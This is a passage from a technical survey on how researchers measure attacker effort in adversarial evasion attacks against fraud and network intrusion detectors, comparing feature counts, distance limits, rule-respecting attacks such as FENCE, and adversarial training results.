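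The program earns one point for every accepted payment, whatever the amount, so it could score well by learning to make tiny payments that earn the fraudster very little. A reward equal to the amount of each accepted payment would be closer to what a fraudster wants.

Lunghi and colleagues also do not treat looking inconspicuous as one of the attacker's goals, because staff see only the few payments that the system marks as suspicious. For payments that reach staff, Cartella and colleagues would count changes to the fields that reviewers check.

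Some classifiers read a customer's payments as a sequence. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) points out that the attacker can often only add payments at the end, so the natural count is the number of added payments. *πCreds* (2026) fixes this number and also limits the total cost of the additions. Its attack starts with copies of the cheapest available transaction and replaces them one at a time, keeping the total within the budget. This budget relates directly to what the attacker has to buy, unlike a distance between feature vectors.

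### Where counting still works

Counting changed features works reasonably well when a fraudster has only a few fields to change and each takes about the same effort. On Melo and colleagues' scale, changing the network details takes 3 points of effort and changing the location takes 4. If an attacker can change only these two, an attack with the fewest changes takes at most a third more effort than the easiest attack. If the attacker can also switch to an entirely different card, it can take up to 16 times as much effort as the easiest attack.

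A bank could count changes to the device, location and email address while keeping the card and the amount fixed. It should count raw fields rather than columns computed from payment history, because the number of those columns that change depends mostly on how many totals and averages the bank computes. For an attack on many payments, the number of payments submitted is a more useful count, because each payment gives the bank another chance to block the card, even if the same field is changed in all of them.

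## Network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detector watches the traffic between computers for attacks such as password guessing, floods of requests and botnet activity, in which a criminal's server controls infected machines. Many machine-learning detectors classify flows instead of single packets. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (2026) defines a flow as a sequence of packets with the same source and destination addresses, ports and protocol. Researchers usually describe each flow by about 80 features, such as packet counts, sizes and timings, which a program called CICFlowMeter extracts. The detector calculates all these features from the packets the attacker sends, so the attacker can't set the features one by one.

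### One act, five changed features

Suppose an attacker's flow has 10 packets with a total of 1,000 bytes and lasts two seconds. The attacker could add ten packets of 40 bytes within the same two seconds, or spread the original packets over four seconds. An attack on the feature vector could also lower the mean packet size and leave everything else alone:

| Flow | Packets | Bytes | Seconds | Mean size | Bytes per second | Packets per second |
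|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 500 | 5 |
| Ten small packets added | 20 | 1,400 | 2 | 70 | 700 | 10 |
| Original packets slowed down | 10 | 1,000 | 4 | 100 | 250 | 2.5 |
| Only the mean size altered | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 70 | 500 | 5 |

Adding the small packets takes one action but changes five features, so the count overstates the attacker's work. Changing only the mean packet size has a count of one, but no attacker can do it, because 1,000 bytes in 10 packets always average 100 bytes. As in the body mass index example, the count does not show that the change is impossible.

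With the full set of features, the count for the added packets would be even higher. For example, the average gap between packets falls from 0.22 to 0.11 seconds. Some detectors divide traffic into time windows and classify each window separately. If the windows last one second and don't overlap, the flow produces two records, and adding packets throughout the flow changes both.

Researchers have tried to separate features that depend on each other from those that don't. *NetDiffuser* (2026) treats the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the gaps as dependent, since all three are calculated from the same gaps. It treats the smallest packet length as relatively independent of features such as the mean packet length. But the added 40-byte packets would lower the smallest length too, unless the flow already contained a packet that small. An attacker's changes can therefore affect two features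 at once even if no fixed equation links them.

### Delay, traffic, lost function and access

If each flow takes two seconds longer, an attacker who guesses 10,000 passwords one after another, with one flow per guess, needs about five and a half extra hours. The ten small packets add only 400 bytes, but this makes the flow 40% larger, so a botnet that already sends as much as its connections allow could complete only about 71% as many flows.

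Either change can also weaken the attack. A flood works by overwhelming the victim, so if each machine sends half as many packets per second, the attacker needs twice as many machines to produce the same traffic. Halving the rate of password guesses only makes that attack take longer.

The two measures don't reflect these differences. Adding packets changes five features and slowing the flow changes three, whether the attacker is guessing passwords or flooding a server. Dividing each change by the feature's original value gives an L∞ of 100% for both actions.

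*Subverting Network Intrusion Detection* partly accounts for attacker effort by including the difficulty of changing each feature in the quantity that the attack optimises. It also defines a measure of attacker effort for judging a detector's robustness. However, it still assigns difficulty to individual features, while the attacker's effort goes into actions that change several features at once.

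To change a feature, the attacker also needs access to the machines that produce the traffic. Someone who scans a stranger's server for open ports controls the packets they send but not the server's replies. A criminal who runs a botnet may control both the infected machine and the server that sends it commands, and so can change the traffic in both directions. Whether a feature is mutable therefore depends on the attack.

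In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues list five things over which an attacker may have power:

- the detector's training data
- knowledge of the features it uses
- knowledge of the trained model
- feedback on its answers
- the manipulation itself, which may act on the traffic or directly on the features

Nassiri and colleagues assume an attacker who already controls at least one device in the monitored network and wants to stay there unnoticed. They cite Apruzzese's group, who criticize many evaluations for making unrealistic assumptions about attackers.

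The number of changed features and the size of the changes describe only the manipulation. An attack that changes two features may still require full knowledge of the model, which few outsiders have. Changing features directly also requires access to the system that calculates them, and an attacker with that much access could probably switch the detector off. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes evasion as impractical, especially against dynamic detectors.

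### Seven attacks on three datasets

*Investigating the practicality of adversarial evasion attacks on network intrusion detection* (Merzouk, Cuppens and colleagues, 2022) measured how many features the attacks changed and by how much, then checked whether the altered records were valid. The study is also a chapter of Merzouk's doctoral thesis, *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (2024). The researchers used three datasets: NSL-KDD, which derives from traffic captured in 1998; UNSW-NB15, from 2015; and CIDDS-001, from 2017. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network and attacked it with seven methods designed for images.

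On UNSW-NB15, which has 196 columns after one-hot encoding, six of the attacks had these results (the seventh, an iterative version of FGSM, had almost the same results as FGSM):

| Attack | Columns changed | L∞ | Value out of range | Fraction in a yes/no column | Several categories at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 196 | 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 196 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
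| C&W, L∞ version | 22.9 | 0.07 | 93.2% | 93.4% | 48.8% |
| C&W, L2 version | 16.0 | 0.20 | 99.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Saliency map | 2.2 | 0.29 | 6.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| C&W, L0 version | 1.2 | 0.48 | 32.8% | 15.2% | 0.02% |

DeepFool made the smallest changes as measured by L∞, but all of its records were invalid. A yes/no column must hold 0 or 1, so changing it by 0.01 makes the record invalid, as does changing it by 0.5. The two attacks that changed the fewest columns produced fewer invalid records, which is consistent with the argument that changing fewer columns breaks fewer rules.

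The number of changed features wasn't a reliable measure of attacker effort either. On the CIDDS-001 dataset, the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack changed an average of only 1.1 columns per record, but it put a fraction in a yes/no column in 99.74% of records. The saliency-map attack changed more columns, 2.01 on average, but did this in only 0.67% of records.

Some of the invalid values are impossible, such as a connection lasting −22 seconds or a time-to-live of 474, when the maximum is 255. Clipping and rounding would correct many of the invalid values, but Merzouk and colleagues deliberately ran all the attacks without clipping. They also took the permitted ranges from the test data, so a value outside those ranges is not always impossible.

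Clipping and rounding would not repair relations between features. Merzouk and colleagues give the example of a record that combines SSH, a remote-login service, with the protocol UDP, but they did not list all such rules or measure how often the attacks broke them. Their figures for individual features do reveal one case. The L2 version of C&W changed the mean size of the sender's packets in 98% of its UNSW-NB15 records, but the number of those packets in only 6% and their bytes in only 4%. At least 88% of the records therefore had a new mean with the old packets and bytes, like the impossible flow in the example. (The analysis may have missed very small changes to the bytes, but the attack had no mechanism for keeping the three features consistent.)

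The only feature that every attack changed frequently was how many of the last 100 connections had the same source and destination. The saliency-map attack changed it in 88% of records. To lower this number, an attacker has to make fewer connections, wait for other traffic to push the old ones out of the last 100, or use another machine. A single changed feature can therefore involve a delay or access to a second computer.

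The study's detection rates probably understate how well the attacks worked. On NSL-KDD, the network detected 74.20% of malicious flows before the attacks and 25.80% after FGSM. On UNSW-NB15, the rates were 88.01% and 11.99%. Each pair adds up to exactly 100%. The saliency-map attack had nearly the same rates, and Merzouk and colleagues know of no clear reason. The likely explanation is that these attacks reversed every classification, so the detector caught exactly the malicious flows it had previously missed. An attacker would have no reason to alter flows that already get through, and on the rest these attacks probably succeeded almost every time.

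### Changing related features together

FENCE, an attack by Alesia Chernikova and Alina Oprea, avoids impossible records by changing related features together. As Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) describe it in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, FENCE groups features linked by rules, such as packets, bytes and mean size, into families. It finds the feature with the largest gradient, changes it, and recalculates the rest of its family. It sets the size of the change by binary search to keep the total L2 distance within the limit. The attack by Sheatsley and colleagues also corrects rule violations.

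Counting the families that FENCE changes would come closer to the number of acts than counting columns. In the packet example, the count would fall from five to one if all five features belonged to the same family. The count would still be rough, because changing one family can take several acts and one act can change several families.

Respecting the rules can also make an attack fail for reasons unrelated to the detector's robustness. Simonetto and colleagues tested three gradient-based attacks on botnet data with 360 linear rules. None lowered the accuracy of any of five neural networks, which stayed between 95.1% and 97.8%. But MoEvA2, the genetic algorithm described earlier, had succeeded on every botnet record against a neural network in 2021. The failure of the gradient-based attacks therefore doesn't establish how few features an attacker could change or how small the changes could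 be.

Han and colleagues avoid the problem by altering the traffic itself in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020). According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), they change the times between packets and insert extra packets, whose size and protocol layer they adjust until the resulting features evade the detector. They need to know how the detector extracts its features but not what model it uses. Changing the timing can slow the attack, and inserting packets adds traffic, so researchers could report the effort in seconds and bytes. They would still have to test separately whether the altered attack achieves its purpose.

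### Training against impossible traffic

Even impossible records could be useful to a defender if training on them protected the detector from real attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this for botnet traffic, Windows malware and text. For botnets, they trained neural networks on three traffic datasets named after the botnets Neris, Rbot and Virut. They used PGD as the unrealistic attack and FENCE as the realistic one. In a preliminary check, none of the PGD records satisfied the rules for botnet data, while all of the FENCE records did.

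The table shows the share of FENCE attacks that each network detected. The number in brackets is the AUC on unaltered traffic, where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation:

| Botnet | Ordinary training | Training with PGD | Training with FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% (97.5) | 100% (97.3) | 100% (96.6) |
| Rbot | 84.9% (63.5) | 100% (63.5) | 100% (59.6) |
| Virut | 70.8% (80.0) | 100% (78.8) | 100% (71.9) |

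Training on impossible records worked as well as training on realistic ones and reduced performance on ordinary traffic less. The test covers only botnet flows, so even a network that called everything a botnet would detect 100% of the attacks. The Neris result is the most convincing, because the ordinary network missed every attack and the retrained one still separated the two classes well. The Rbot networks were not much better than guessing. The paper's text gives figures of 96% and 99.70% for the effect of PGD training, which don't match its table.

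The malware case was very different. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits Windows programs and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. An ordinary random forest detected 76.3% of the altered programs. Training with PGD raised the rate to only 76.8%, while training with AIMED raised it to 95.2%. Training with MoEvA2 lowered it slightly, to 75.8%, even though all its records satisfied the written rules. Generating four times as many unrealistic records made no difference.

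Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues explain the contrast by the direction and size of the changes. They measure direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two perturbations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To measure size, they divide the distance an attack moves a record by the distance to the nearest genuine record of the class the attacker wants. The similarity between PGD and FENCE was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets, but between PGD and AIMED it was only 0.39 for malware. AIMED also moved malware records 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless program, while PGD moved them 0.02 times that distance.

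The direction of the changes explains the results better than their size does. On the Neris data, FENCE moved records about four times as far as PGD (0.49 against 0.12), yet training with PGD gave full protection against FENCE. In the text experiments, the realistic and unrealistic attacks had similar directions and moved almost equally far, but training with the unrealistic one gave only partial protection. On film reviews, for example, it raised accuracy under the realistic attack from 5.5% to 9.3%, while training with the realistic attack raised it to 17.7%.

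In botnet detection, PGD changed every mutable feature, while FENCE changed only a few in most records. Both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. A defender who judged PGD by the number of features it changed would have rejected records that turned out to be useful for training.

### Studies from 2026

Recent studies still limit the size of changes, but some also restrict which features an attacker can alter and check the results for consistency. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) divides flow features into three groups. The attacker can set some directly, such as the number of bytes sent, and can influence others by repeating behaviour across many flows. Remote machines or the network determine the rest. The simulated attacker changes only the first group, within an L∞ limit,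 and the program may then recalculate totals that depend on those features. The paper calls this a stress test and doesn't claim that editing packets could produce every altered record.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) lets the attacker change 42 of the 82 features in a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset. The features the attacker cannot change include the server's replies. Zaro limits the L∞ size of the change, ε, after taking logarithms and standardising, and also reports what the limit means in the original units, which makes it much easier to judge than ε alone. At ε = 0.2, an attacker can multiply or divide a typical feature by about 1.9, and at ε = 0.5 by about 5.

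Zaro then checked eight equations that hold for every genuine flow, such as bytes per second being equal to total bytes divided by duration. On average, between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke an equation that involved a changed feature. The share was already 74–81% at ε = 0.05. Reducing the limit hardly helped because even a small change to one term breaks an exact equation unless the other terms change to match.

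Zaro repeated the main attacks while recalculating the dependent features after every step. The table shows the lowest detection rate under any of these attacks with ε up to 0.2, when the detector wrongly flags about 1% of normal flows:

| Detector | Equations ignored | Equations enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 94.3% |
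| Transformer | 94.6% | 93.2% |

Most of the original records were impossible, but they led to nearly the same assessment of each detector as the repaired ones. This supports using impossible records to compare models on these data. Zaro acknowledges that satisfying the eight equations can't guarantee that a matching sequence of packets exists, so even the repaired records may not correspond to real traffic. But in *FraudBench*, enforcing the rules changed the results drastically, so a researcher has to check each dataset before relying on unrepaired records.

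The convolutional network's results also show how much the detection rate depends on the limit. Under the strongest attack, the rate was 90.9% at ε = 0.2 but only 18.7% at ε = 0.5. Zaro treats the larger limit as a stress test, because multiplying a typical feature by five is a large change. But a large change can take little effort. For a feature with typical spread, ε = 0.5 allows an attacker to increase the number of packets from 10 to about 54. At 40 bytes each, the 44 extra packets total 1,760 bytes, less than a short email.

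### Distance as a stress test

Count and size are practical measures because they are easy to calculate and the attacks that use them are fast. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds per botnet record for PGD and 0.95 seconds for FENCE. At those rates, 100,000 records would take PGD a little over three hours and FENCE about 26. AIMED took 45 seconds per malware file, over 22,000 times as long as PGD. Anyone can also run PGD from a standard library and compare the results with other studies that used the same limit and scaling.

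A distance limit can also support a guarantee against evasion. Every real flow within the limit has a feature vector within the limit, so if no such vector evades the detector, no such flow does either. Zaro tested this with the kind of exact search that Kantchelian and colleagues developed for tree ensembles. At ε = 0.2, the search proved that at least 99.8% of the sampled attack flows could not evade the random forest. For XGBoost, the figure was 100.0% after rounding. The proof holds even if some of the vectors are impossible in real traffic, because including them only makes the test harder to pass.

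The guarantee covers only changes that stay within the limit and leave the fixed features alone. An attacker who adds 200 small packets to the ten-packet flow sends only 8,000 more bytes but far exceeds a typical limit at ε = 0.2. Over a protocol such as TCP, the victim's machine would normally acknowledge the extra data, and these acknowledgements would change features that Zaro holds fixed. A real attack can therefore fall outside the test even though it takes little effort.

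For the same reason, success rates in the feature space can either overstate or understate the danger, although *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes overstatement as systematic. They overstate it when the attack may use impossible records and make large enough changes. They can understate it when the limit allows smaller changes than a real attacker can make, as in the malware case, where AIMED moved records much further than PGD did.

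An attacker can also switch to a different kind of attack. To simulate this, Zaro removed one type of attack at a time from the training data and tested whether the detector recognised it. On average, the random forest detected 76.2% of the flows from the removed type, XGBoost 40.2%, the convolutional network 25.8% and the transformer 22.8%. The random forest and XGBoost had been equally robust to small changes, but XGBoost caught about half as many of the unfamiliar attacks. Some of the averages include very small groups, such as 32 web attacks per run, but the gap remained when Zaro used only the four largest types, and it also appeared in a second dataset.
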